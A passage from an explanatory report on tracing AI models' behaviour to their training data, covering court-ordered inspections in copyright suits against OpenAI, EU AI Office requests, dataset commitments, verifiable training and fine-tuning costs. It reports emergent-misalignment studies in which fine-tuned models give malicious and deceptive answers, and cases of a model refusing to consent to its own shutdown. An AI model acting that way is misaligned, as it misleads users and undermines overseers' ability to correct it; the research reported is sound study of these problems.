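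| Independent audit | The auditor | Membership, and influence if the auditor also has the weights | The auditor, and the developer to show everything | Mostly proposals |
| Cryptographic proof | A verifier, or nobody | That a particular dataset produced the model | Mainly the mathematics | Small models |

### Inspection under court order

In 2024, OpenAI agreed to show its training data to representatives of Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and other authors who were suing it. Futurism reported that this was the first time the company had let outsiders see the data. The representatives had to use a computer without internet access in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters.

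The New York Times and the publishers of the Daily News gained similar access in their own lawsuits in New York. When they asked OpenAI to identify which of their articles it had trained on, OpenAI replied that it couldn't easily do so and invited them to search the data themselves. In November 2024, the publishers and OpenAI each described the inspection in a joint letter to the judge (News Plaintiffs, 2024).

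OpenAI had put several hundred terabytes of text on a file system, along with a virtual machine for searching it and hundreds of software tools. By the date of the letter, the publishers' lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days there. They had found millions of the publishers' works and didn't know how many more there were. They complained of nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week. OpenAI blamed badly formed searches that overwhelmed the system, and said the interruptions stopped once the experts followed its advice.

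Later that month, the experts lost programs and search results on one of the machines. The publishers said OpenAI's engineers had erased them. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that a settings change the publishers had requested wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the publishers only needed to rerun their searches. On either account, experts who work on a developer's machines depend on the developer to keep their work intact.

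The two sides also disagree about whether the inspection was necessary. OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools for searching the training data efficiently. In a July 2026 motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of hiding searches it had already run for their content, some of them before the first publisher sued. They say the searches came to light in April 2026, when a company witness testified for a second time, and they want the court to penalise OpenAI. The court had not ruled on the motion by early September. If the accusation is true, OpenAI could have told the publishers which articles it had used without requiring them to inspect the data in San Francisco.

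### What the searches found

By September 2026, five groups of publishers were claiming rights in more than 10.8 million works. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) reports that the publishers' experts believe OpenAI trained on 6.3 million of these, or about 58%. OpenAI argues there is no evidence it copied the other 4.5 million.

These numbers depend on what counts as a match. The Times and the Daily News group are asking for immediate judgment only on articles that have at least 80% of their three-word sequences in OpenAI's copy and share a run of 16 words with it. A 500-word article contains 498 three-word sequences, and changing one word in the middle breaks three of them, so the article could have up to 33 scattered changes and still meet the 80% threshold. The publishers want a jury to consider the articles that fall short.

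Searching the data was far more productive than extracting the articles from the models. Experts for The Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used over 250 million prompts and some models unavailable to the public. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), they recovered parts of less than 2.6% of those publishers' works. Where they recovered anything, they got under 4.4% of the text on average. OpenAI presents these results as evidence that its models rarely copy, but they are also evidence that extraction misses most of a model's training data, even with resources that few outsiders have.

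The publishers' experts had the training data and could query the models, a situation close to one that Zhang and colleagues study. In principle, the experts could have trained a proxy model and estimated how much each article influenced a given answer. But the lawsuits depend on whether OpenAI copied the articles and whether the law excuses the copying. In their reported work on the training data, the experts only matched text.

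A novelist who isn't part of a lawsuit gets little from such an inspection, because both sides have blacked out large parts of their public filings, including the number of books OpenAI downloaded from pirate sites. The process is also slow. The models at issue in the authors' case came out between 2020 and 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced them with much more capable ones.

### Requests from the EU's AI Office

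The European Commission can ask developers about their training data without going to court. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it request the technical documentation that developers have to keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether they comply with the Act. The documentation covers where the training data came from and how the developer selected it.

If this information isn't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also do this to investigate systemic risks, meaning serious dangers from the most capable models. Officials can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

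Neither article mentions access to the training set. Officials could argue that they need some access to check a developer's answers, but the developer might dispute that. If they had only the model, they could run membership tests and try to extract text, despite the weaknesses of both methods. They could also run attribution if they had both the data and the weights, but they have little reason to, because the Act doesn't limit how much a book may influence a chatbot.

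The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these rules. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that the Office also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties. Euractiv reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine if it still doesn't answer.

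The questions were about compliance, so the replies may describe policies and procedures without identifying any books. The officials must also protect trade secrets, so a novelist might never see the answers. She would have to trust the developer to answer truthfully and the AI Office to notice if it didn't.

The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler. The channel could be more useful than a questionnaire for finding undisclosed data, because an employee who built a training set may know of a source that the developer left out.

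### Attribution by the developer

A developer could run attribution itself and report the scores, so that others would not need to inspect its data. Anthropic's researchers did this for the shutdown refusal, but as research rather than as a public service.

Cheng and colleagues expected most companies to keep attribution private. Private use improves a developer's models, while public use would let authors discover copying and critics trace bad answers to bad data. Cheng and colleagues also thought governments were very unlikely to require public access.

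Two proposed compromises might make companies more willing to trace outputs to their training data. A developer could report the source of an influential passage, such as a website or publisher, without showing the text. Or it could run attribution on only part of its training data.

The second compromise could distort payments. Suppose three books influenced an answer, with scores of 2, 1 and 7, and the developer licensed the first two but pirated the third. If the developer scores only the licensed books, the first author gets two-thirds of the royalty. If it scored all three, that author would get one-fifth and the author of the pirated book would get seven-tenths.

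At least one licence already depends on attribution. In September 2025, STIM, the society that collects royalties for Swedish songwriters, began offering AI companies a licence to train on its members' songs. The licence requires them to use software that traces generated music back to the songs that influenced it. An outside firm called Sureel supplies the software, so songwriters don't have to trust the AI company to do its own attribution. They still have to trust the attribution scores, which can be inaccurate even with full access to the training data.

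A more radical proposal is to build models that keep their sources separate. OpenMined's *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* (2025) argues that attribution is difficult because training adds together the effects of different examples. Different data can give the same total, as with the program that outputs a mean. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, proposes that a model learn common skills such as grammar from everyone's data but store knowledge specific to one source separately. A novelist could then allow the model to use her book for some answers and not for others.

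Separation can make a model less accurate. OpenMined cites an experiment on recognising handwritten digits in which accuracy fell from 98.69% to 96.29% when researchers divided dissimilar data among several models and averaged the models. The proposal also rests on three assumptions that OpenMined says still need testing, including that a network can separate general knowledge from knowledge specific to a source. Even if the assumptions hold, the method wouldn't help trace the answers of a chatbot already trained in the usual way.

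### Auditors in a secure environment

An independent auditor could work under conditions like those in San Francisco but on behalf of the public. The auditor would see all the training data, and the novelist would receive only the answer to her question. This would avoid most of the harm that publication could do to privacy and trade secrets.

An audit that includes attribution would need much more equipment than a text search. Chang and colleagues used 87 terabytes to store compressed gradients for 160 billion tokens. At the same rate, 10 trillion tokens would need about 5,400 terabytes, compared with roughly 40 for the text. The auditor would also need the model's weights and enough processors to compute the gradients, and would probably have to borrow the developer's processors. To reduce these requirements, the auditor could draw a random sample and estimate the novel's rank from it.

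An auditor could also certify that a dataset meets a standard, for example that the developer had permission to use everything in it. Matulionyte, in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* (2026), compares certification with publishing datasets and publishing summaries. She finds that each approach has problems with effectiveness, feasibility, cost, or the protection of secrets and privacy, and that each suits some datasets better than others. A certificate could reassure a novelist that a developer hadn't pirated her book, but she couldn't use it to find out how much the book had influenced a model's answer.

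An auditor can examine only the data that the developer provides. If the developer leaves a collection of pirated books out of the secure environment, no search there will find them.

### Committing to a dataset

A developer can make it harder to change its story later by publishing a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of the whole training set. A standard method uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same one. The method works like this:

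1. The developer computes the hash of every document.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then pairs up the results and hashes those, until only one hash is left.
3. It publishes this final hash when it trains the model.
4. If a novelist asks about her book, the developer sends her the hashes that her book's hash was paired with at each stage.
5. She hashes her own copy, combines it with the hashes she received, and checks that she arrives at the published one.

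The proof is small because each stage halves the number of hashes. OLMo's 3.2 billion documents would require 32 stages, so the novelist would receive 32 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about one kilobyte. If the developer first sorts the documents by hash, it can also prove that a file is absent by showing two neighbouring entries, one with a hash below the file's and one with a hash above it.

The commitment lets the novelist check whether her novel is on the developer's list of training documents without having to trust the developer's answer. But even an extra space in her copy changes its hash, so the developer could honestly prove that the hash is not on the list even though the novel is. The commitment also does not prove that the developer trained the model on the listed documents, or that it used no others.

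### Checking the training run

Confirming that a model was trained on the listed data requires someone to check the training itself. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights.

The simplest check is to repeat part of the training. CleverHans' *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021) explains how this works. The developer saves checkpoints and records the data and settings used between them. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one with the recorded data and settings, and compares the result with the developer's checkpoint. If the developer used different data, the weights should come out differently.

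Small random variations in the computation prevent the retrained weights from matching the developer's exactly, even if the developer is honest. CleverHans therefore allows a tolerance of about one hundredth of the average difference between two models trained independently on the same data. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), remove the need for a tolerance by controlling how the processors round numbers. They reproduced training exactly on three types of graphics processor, for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million.

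The verifier also has to know that the run started from scratch. Otherwise, a developer could train a model on pirated books, call the result its starting point, and keep accurate records of everything that followed. Choi and colleagues prevent this by having the developer commit in advance to a random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training. They also test the checkpoints, because a model predicts an example unusually well just after training on it. If a checkpoint doesn't do this for the examples that the developer says it was just trained on, the record is probably false.

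All of these checks require the verifier to see the data, much as an auditor does. But the verifier no longer has to take the developer's word that the data provided are the data that trained the model. Once satisfied of that, the verifier could also run attribution, since the same records include the checkpoints that methods such as TracIn need.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To prove how it trained a model, a developer would first publish commitments to the data and the weights. It would then write out every calculation in the training run as a set of equations and use cryptographic software to produce a proof that the equations all hold for the committed data. A verifier could check the proof without seeing any of the data.

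*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, describes a method in which a data owner and a developer each commit to a dataset. The developer then proves that it trained correctly and shows how much the two datasets overlap, without revealing any of the records to the auditor. A publisher could use something similar to learn how much of its catalogue a developer had used.

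These proofs require a lot of computing, which makes them difficult to use. The Delft method works for linear and logistic regression, which are simple statistical models. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* also uses logistic regression, on 262,144 records with 1,024 measurements each. In symposium slides from January 2025, Bellet, a researcher at the French institute Inria, described a method for proving that training had protected people's privacy, and put its practical limit at models with about 10,000 weights.

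Some systems can handle larger networks. Kaizen, from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. The larger OLMo 3 model has 3,200 times as many weights as that classifier.

In principle, a developer could use the same technique to prove that it had calculated a novel's influence score correctly on the committed data. The novelist would then get her score without having to trust the developer's calculation. Proving the attribution would require computation beyond that needed to prove the training.

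### Whether anything is missing

Shen and colleagues distinguish the precision of a dataset disclosure from its recall. Precision is the share of the disclosed data that the developer used, and recall is the share of the used data that the developer disclosed. If a developer trained on 1,000 sources and lists 800 of them and no others, the disclosure has 100% precision but 80% recall.

Precision is much easier to check than recall, because an inspector can run membership tests on sources from the list. To check recall the same way, the inspector would have to guess the names of the 200 missing sources.

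Repeating the training run avoids the guesswork, because hidden data should change the weights whatever they are. But repeating all of it costs as much as training the model. Suppose a verifier divides the run into 1,000 segments and repeats m of them, chosen at random. If the developer used hidden data in a fraction f of the segments, the chance of catching it is about

1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

If the developer hid data in 50 of the 1,000 segments, a verifier who repeats 59 segments chosen at random has a 95% chance of catching it, using about 6% of the training compute. If the developer hid one novel in one segment, the same check has only a 5.9% chance of finding it, and the verifier would have to repeat 950 segments to reach 95%. Spot checks can therefore expose a large hidden collection with little compute relative to training, but they give a single author little protection.

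Even a complete record of training may not show where the text originally came from. A developer could use another model to generate summaries and imitations of a pirated novel, then train only on those. The record would be accurate and every segment would pass verification, but the novel wouldn't be in it, so attribution would trace the model's outputs to the summaries and imitations instead.

Developers may also have deleted some of the data before anyone asks to see it. Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the authors' brief in the New York litigation, says that OpenAI downloaded books from the pirate site LibGen, used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and deleted the files in the summer of 2022 because of legal concerns. According to the brief, these are the only training collections OpenAI has ever deleted. OpenAI has fought to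 keep its messages with lawyers about the deletion private. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the judge said OpenAI's changes of position were "not a good look".

OpenAI first opened its data to inspection two years after deleting the LibGen files. Experts could have searched all the data in San Francisco without finding a book that had been only in those files, even though GPT-3 had learned from it. The authors had to rely on other evidence, such as internal documents. Their brief mentions records that OpenAI made while deleting the files, but the public version redacts the contents of those records.

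## Fine-tuning interfaces, where the user supplies the data

Customers of a fine-tuning interface can keep a copy of every example they upload, whereas the authors suing OpenAI couldn't search the books it had deleted. Zhang and colleagues rely on customers' access to their own examples in their third premise, that many services let users fine-tune a model on their own data.

What customers can learn from the fine-tuning examples they supply depends on what the service lets them do and on how much of the model's behaviour comes from earlier training.

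### How a fine-tuning interface works

Google's service for its closed Gemini models works like this:

1. The customer prepares a file of examples, each with a prompt and the reply the model should give. Google Cloud, the division that sells access to Google's models, suggests 100 examples or more.
2. The customer uploads the file, picks a model and starts a job.
3. Google trains the model on the examples. To save computing power, it can train an adapter, a small set of weights that works alongside the original ones.
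4. The customer sends prompts to the tuned model, which runs on Google's servers. It can also compare checkpoints from different stages of the job.

Google Cloud's overview of the service describes no way to download the weights or obtain gradients. The customer knows exactly what data went into the fine-tuning job but can therefore study the resulting model only by querying it.

With some methods, the customer may not know all the text the model learned from. In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and rules for scoring replies. The model writes several replies to each prompt, and training favours the ones that score well. These replies aren't in the customer's file. A customer that scores them with its own program can record them as they arrive, but one that uses a ready-made scorer may lack some of the examples needed to trace an output.

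### Who still offers fine-tuning

Since Zhang and colleagues' 2025 paper, OpenAI has started to close its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. In July, it also excluded organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

Customers can keep using a tuned model until OpenAI shuts down its base model, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will happen on 14 January. In the eight days before that, a customer will be able to query its tuned GPT-4.1 but not train another version with some of the examples left out. It will still have all its fine-tuning data but will have lost the most direct way to measure what each part of the data did.

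OpenAI didn't explain the decision in its notice. Tessl, a software company, links it to better base models, which need less fine-tuning. As recently as 2025, OpenAI recommended fine-tuning to businesses and compared it to having a suit tailored.

Google is still making more models available for fine-tuning. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026. Google also launched several Gemini 4 models that month, but did not mention fine-tuning in its announcements of them.

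As of June 2026, Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, planned to let existing customers fine-tune GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until at least April 2027. The tuned models would run until October 2027, about nine months longer than tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's own service.

Both companies also offer fine-tuning for open-weight models. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* gives Llama 3.1 as an example, and Microsoft added several models in late 2025, including Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

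It is still reasonable to assume that many services offer fine-tuning, but less so than in 2025. Someone who wants to explain a leading closed model's behaviour may find that its provider doesn't let customers fine-tune it.

### Comparing the model before and after

A bank might fine-tune a model on its letters to customers and then find that the model refuses when asked to consent to its own shutdown. The bank should first ask the original model the same question. If the original refuses 30 times out of 100 and the tuned model 32 times, the letters probably had little effect on the refusals. The margin of error on that two-point difference is about 13 points either way.

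If the tuned model refuses 80 times, fine-tuning changed its behavior. The bank could then fine-tune the original model on an equal number of unrelated letters. If this second tuned model also refuses 80 times, the cause is probably the fine-tuning process and not anything particular to the bank's letters.

These comparisons require very few resources, and they partly separate the effects of the bank's data from those of pretraining. They measure the effect of the letters as a whole, so the bank needs further analysis to find out which letters mattered.

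An influence function would require gradients. If the bank had fine-tuned an open-weight model, it could download the original weights, repeat the training on its own machines and compute the gradients there. For a closed model, it could fine-tune an open-weight proxy on the examples it already has. But the proxy's pretraining would differ from the closed model's. In Zhang and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, the target and the proxy of the same architecture started from the same public model, an advantage the bank wouldn't have.

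### The cost of repeated fine-tuning

The bank could also avoid gradients by rerunning the fine-tuning job without some of the letters. This is leave-one-out retraining applied only to the last stage of training.

The same method could help divide royalties. Suppose a publisher fine-tunes a chatbot on 1,000 passages, 50 from each of 20 novelists, and wants to know how much each passage contributed to an answer. It would need one fine-tuning job with all the passages and 1,000 jobs that each leave out one passage, or 1,001 in total. If it only wants to compare the novelists, it can leave out one novelist's passages at a time, which takes 21 jobs.

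Providers usually charge by the training token. Google Cloud counts the tokens in the customer's file and multiplies that count by the number of epochs, or passes through the data. If the publisher's passages average 500 tokens and the job runs for two epochs, each full job uses 1 million training tokens.

Training is noisy, so the publisher should also repeat each job and average the results. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, used 12 models for every test, each trained with different starting values and a different order of examples. The costs below assume $5 per million training tokens, but actual prices depend on the provider and the model.

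| What each job leaves out | Repeats | Jobs | Training tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passage | 1 | 1,001 | 1 billion | $5,000 |
| One passage | 12 | 12,012 | 12 billion | $60,000 |
| One novelist | 1 | 21 | 20 million | $100 |
| One novelist | 12 | 252 | 240 million | $1,200 |

There is a simple rule behind these figures. If the publisher divides its data into k equal groups and leaves out each group once, the total cost, including the job with all the data, is exactly k times the price of one full job:

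1 + k(1 − 1/k) = k

The publisher can save money by testing each novelist first, then testing single passages only from the novelists who turn out to matter. Testing one novelist's 50 passages separately would add 50 jobs, or about $250 without repeats.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* says that every project can run at least one tuning job at a time by default and must request permission to run more. If each job took an hour and the publisher ran them one after another, the 252 jobs would take ten and a half days and the 12,012 jobs about 16 months.

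Even accurate results could mislead the publisher about royalties. If the original model had already learned from a famous novelist's books in pretraining, leaving her 50 passages out of fine-tuning might hardly change the answer. The publisher would measure only what the passages added after pretraining.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a much harder case, because the model's behaviour looks nothing like its fine-tuning data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without being asked to. *Follow the Gradient* recounts that the models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code.

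Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't give these harmful answers, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code presented as educational material. So the harmful answers depended on both the insecure code and the context in which the model saw it. A customer could make the same comparisons by running only a few jobs through a fine-tuning interface.

The EleutherAI researchers looked for the individual examples responsible. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice instead of insecure code, then asked it 44 questions, ten times each. The questions included what it would do as ruler of the world and how to put out burning oil. Another model graded the replies. More than 95% of OLMo's replies were acceptable before fine-tuning, and about 45% were misaligned afterwards.

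The researchers ranked the examples by influence, removed a fifth of them and retrained:

| Examples removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The most influential 20% | about 40% |
| The least influential 20% | almost 55% |

Removing some of the examples made the model worse, even though every example in the set was bad advice. When the researchers trained on only 5% of the examples, the rate ranged from 20% to 60%, depending on which ones they chose.

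These are good results for attribution, since the ranking predicted the direction of the change. They also show that much of the data is redundant. If 1,180 randomly chosen examples can be removed with no visible effect, removing a single example will almost never have a visible effect.

Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, looked for the cause of misalignment in individual tokens. They measured how much fine-tuning raised the probability of each token in the training replies, then fine-tuned a fresh model while ignoring the tokens with the largest increases. This cut misalignment by a factor of 23 in a Llama model and 36 in a Qwen model. Ignoring the same number of random tokens had no effect.

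In the Llama model, the influential tokens were related more to how confidently the replies gave flawed advice than to their medical vocabulary. The EleutherAI researchers likewise found that their most influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but these traits only partly explained the influence ranking.

### What a customer could have found

Both studies used open-weight models. Through an interface, a customer could measure misalignment only by collecting replies, and small differences would be hard to detect. With 440 replies from each of 12 models, the margin of error on the difference between two versions would be about two percentage points. In practice it would be larger, because replies to the same question resemble each other and models trained on the same data vary. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples changed the misalignment rate by about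 five points. The customer could probably detect a change that large, but would first need a way to find those examples.

One example's effect would be too small to measure in practice. If 1,000 examples contributed equally to a rate of 45%, each would account for 0.045 percentage points. To detect a change of that size, the customer would need nearly 10 million replies from every version of the model. Testing all 1,001 versions would cost over $7 million at 200 tokens per reply and $3.75 per million tokens, one of the rates Google Cloud lists for Gemini 3.8 Flash from January 2027.

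Some interfaces return the probabilities of a reply as well as its text. Customers could use these to measure how their training data affects a particular reply without collecting millions of others, but they would still have to repeat the training to average out the noise.

The customer could also rank examples without gradients. The EleutherAI researchers tried WildGuard, a program that estimates how harmful a text is. For career advice, removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing those it rated least harmful raised misalignment only to about 47%. WildGuard worked better for choosing small sets to train on.

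A more promising approach is to rank the examples on an open-weight proxy and then test the ranking on the closed model. The customer would fine-tune the closed model on all the examples, then without the top-ranked fifth, without the bottom-ranked fifth and without a random fifth. Repeating each of these four runs 12 times takes 48 jobs and costs about as much as 41 jobs on the full dataset. Influence scores transfer imperfectly between models, so the test might fail, but a clear difference would be evidence about the closed model.

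### How much comes from pretraining

Even if such a test shows the customer that insecure code made its model malicious, a file of flawed programs doesn't explain how to deceive someone or what a tyrant would want. The model presumably learned that in earlier training.

The two causes may work only in combination. In this invented example, the figures are the share of harmful answers:

| | Fine-tuned without insecure code | Fine-tuned with insecure code |
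|---|---|---|
| Pretraining without villains | 0% | 0% |
| Pretraining with villains | 0% | 40% |

Removing the insecure code lowers the rate by 40 points, and so does removing the villains. The two effects add up to 80 points, twice the 40 to be explained. Shapley values would give each cause 20 points. But the customer can't change the pretraining, so it can compare only the two figures in the bottom row and would credit all 40 points to the code.

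That is the right answer if the customer wants to know whether removing the code would fix its model, but it doesn't fully explain where the harmful answers came from.

Some evidence suggests that real models work this way. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* describes a related experiment in which models fine-tuned on facts from a particular century then reasoned as if they were living in it. The models must have already known about the century, and the facts only prompted them to take on the role. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning may similarly bring out a harmful character that models learned from their pretraining text.

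*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) tried to trace this character to its sources using persona features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that go with a certain kind of character. The researchers took the web documents most strongly associated with such features in Gemma and Llama models and wrote a matching prompt for each. Fine-tuning on these pairs, with the documents tidied up but their content unchanged, didn't produce coherent misalignment. Coherent misalignment did appear after fine-tuning on 1,000 synthetic pairs that another model had written from the same documents.

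A strong association between a document and a harmful character doesn't prove that training on the document would produce that character. The synthetic pairs show that something in the documents could be turned into effective training data, but the rewriting may have supplied the crucial part. The experiment also used fine-tuning, so it doesn't establish what effect the documents had during pretraining.

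A fine-tuned model's behaviour also depends on how the provider runs the training. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who added a penalty during fine-tuning that confined a model's bad behaviour to the subject of its fine-tuning data. The same examples can therefore produce broad misalignment with one training method and not with another. Customers normally have to accept most of the provider's training choices.

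### Confidential data and disclosure rules

The bank can trace some of its model's behaviour to its letters, but the people who use the model can't, because they don't have the letters. The letters contain names, debts and complaints, so the bank has good reason not to publish them. If its chatbot gives someone bad advice about a loan, that person can't trace the advice to the letters, just as a novelist can't trace ChatGPT's output to its training data.

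The bank also has to trust the provider with the letters. A reply in *Privacy on Gemini Finetuning*, a thread on a Google forum, quotes Google's terms, which forbid training on customers' data without their permission. This protects the bank but also keeps the letters out of the candidate set for any other model.

The European Commission lets providers leave such data out of their summaries of training content, because the section on user data doesn't cover customer data used to fine-tune a model "for specific purposes". So Google wouldn't have to mention the bank's letters in its summary for Gemini.

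If the bank changes a model so much that it legally becomes the provider of the modified model, it has to publish its own summary, which should cover only the data the bank added. The summary must name the original model and link to that model's summary if there is one. A reader would then have descriptions of the bank's data and Google's, but would not see the text in either dataset.

California's AB 2013 also applies to companies that fine-tune or substantially modify models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026). The firm advises companies to check whether they count as developers and where their training data came from. A developer that isn't exempt has to answer the same twelve questions as OpenAI, but its customers still wouldn't get the training examples.

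A provider could offer attribution without exposing anyone's data. It has both the weights and the customer's examples during the fine-tuning job, so it could compute an influence score for each example and return only the scores. A bank that fine-tuned a model on its letters, for example, would learn which letters most influenced an output, and the provider would keep its weights private. The provider could also run the same calculation on its pretraining data and report that data's share of the total influence.

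### Reasons to restrict fine-tuning

Researchers have found that fine-tuning can also reveal some of the provider's own data, by making a model reproduce text that it memorised in pretraining and would not otherwise output. If the text is private or under copyright, the provider could face complaints and lawsuits, so it has a reason to limit who can fine-tune its models and to screen the data users upload.

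Emergent misalignment gives providers another reason to limit fine-tuning. A customer with no bad intentions could upload careless advice and get back a model that is dangerous on other subjects. OpenAI hasn't cited either risk as its reason for closing the service, but both would make it harder to offer fine-tuning on the most capable models.

For someone investigating pretraining data, any text that leaks this way has the same limits as other extracted text.

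### What the third premise supports

Anyone who fine-tunes a closed model is in the situation the third premise describes, where the data are known and the model is hidden. Methods like those Zhang and colleagues tested could help such a customer find mislabelled examples, choose better ones or explain a change in the model's behaviour. The researchers' GPT-2 experiment was an example of this situation.

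But Zhang and colleagues also want attribution to serve people seeking payment for work a developer has used. A fine-tuning customer is usually in the opposite position, because it chose the data and pays the developer. The publisher with 20 novelists is an exception, but even in that case the passages account only for what fine-tuning added.

Users' access to their own fine-tuning data doesn't help them trace the answers of a chatbot that someone else trained. A novelist who uploaded her book to a fine-tuning interface would know that the tuned model had been trained on it, but not whether the original model had.
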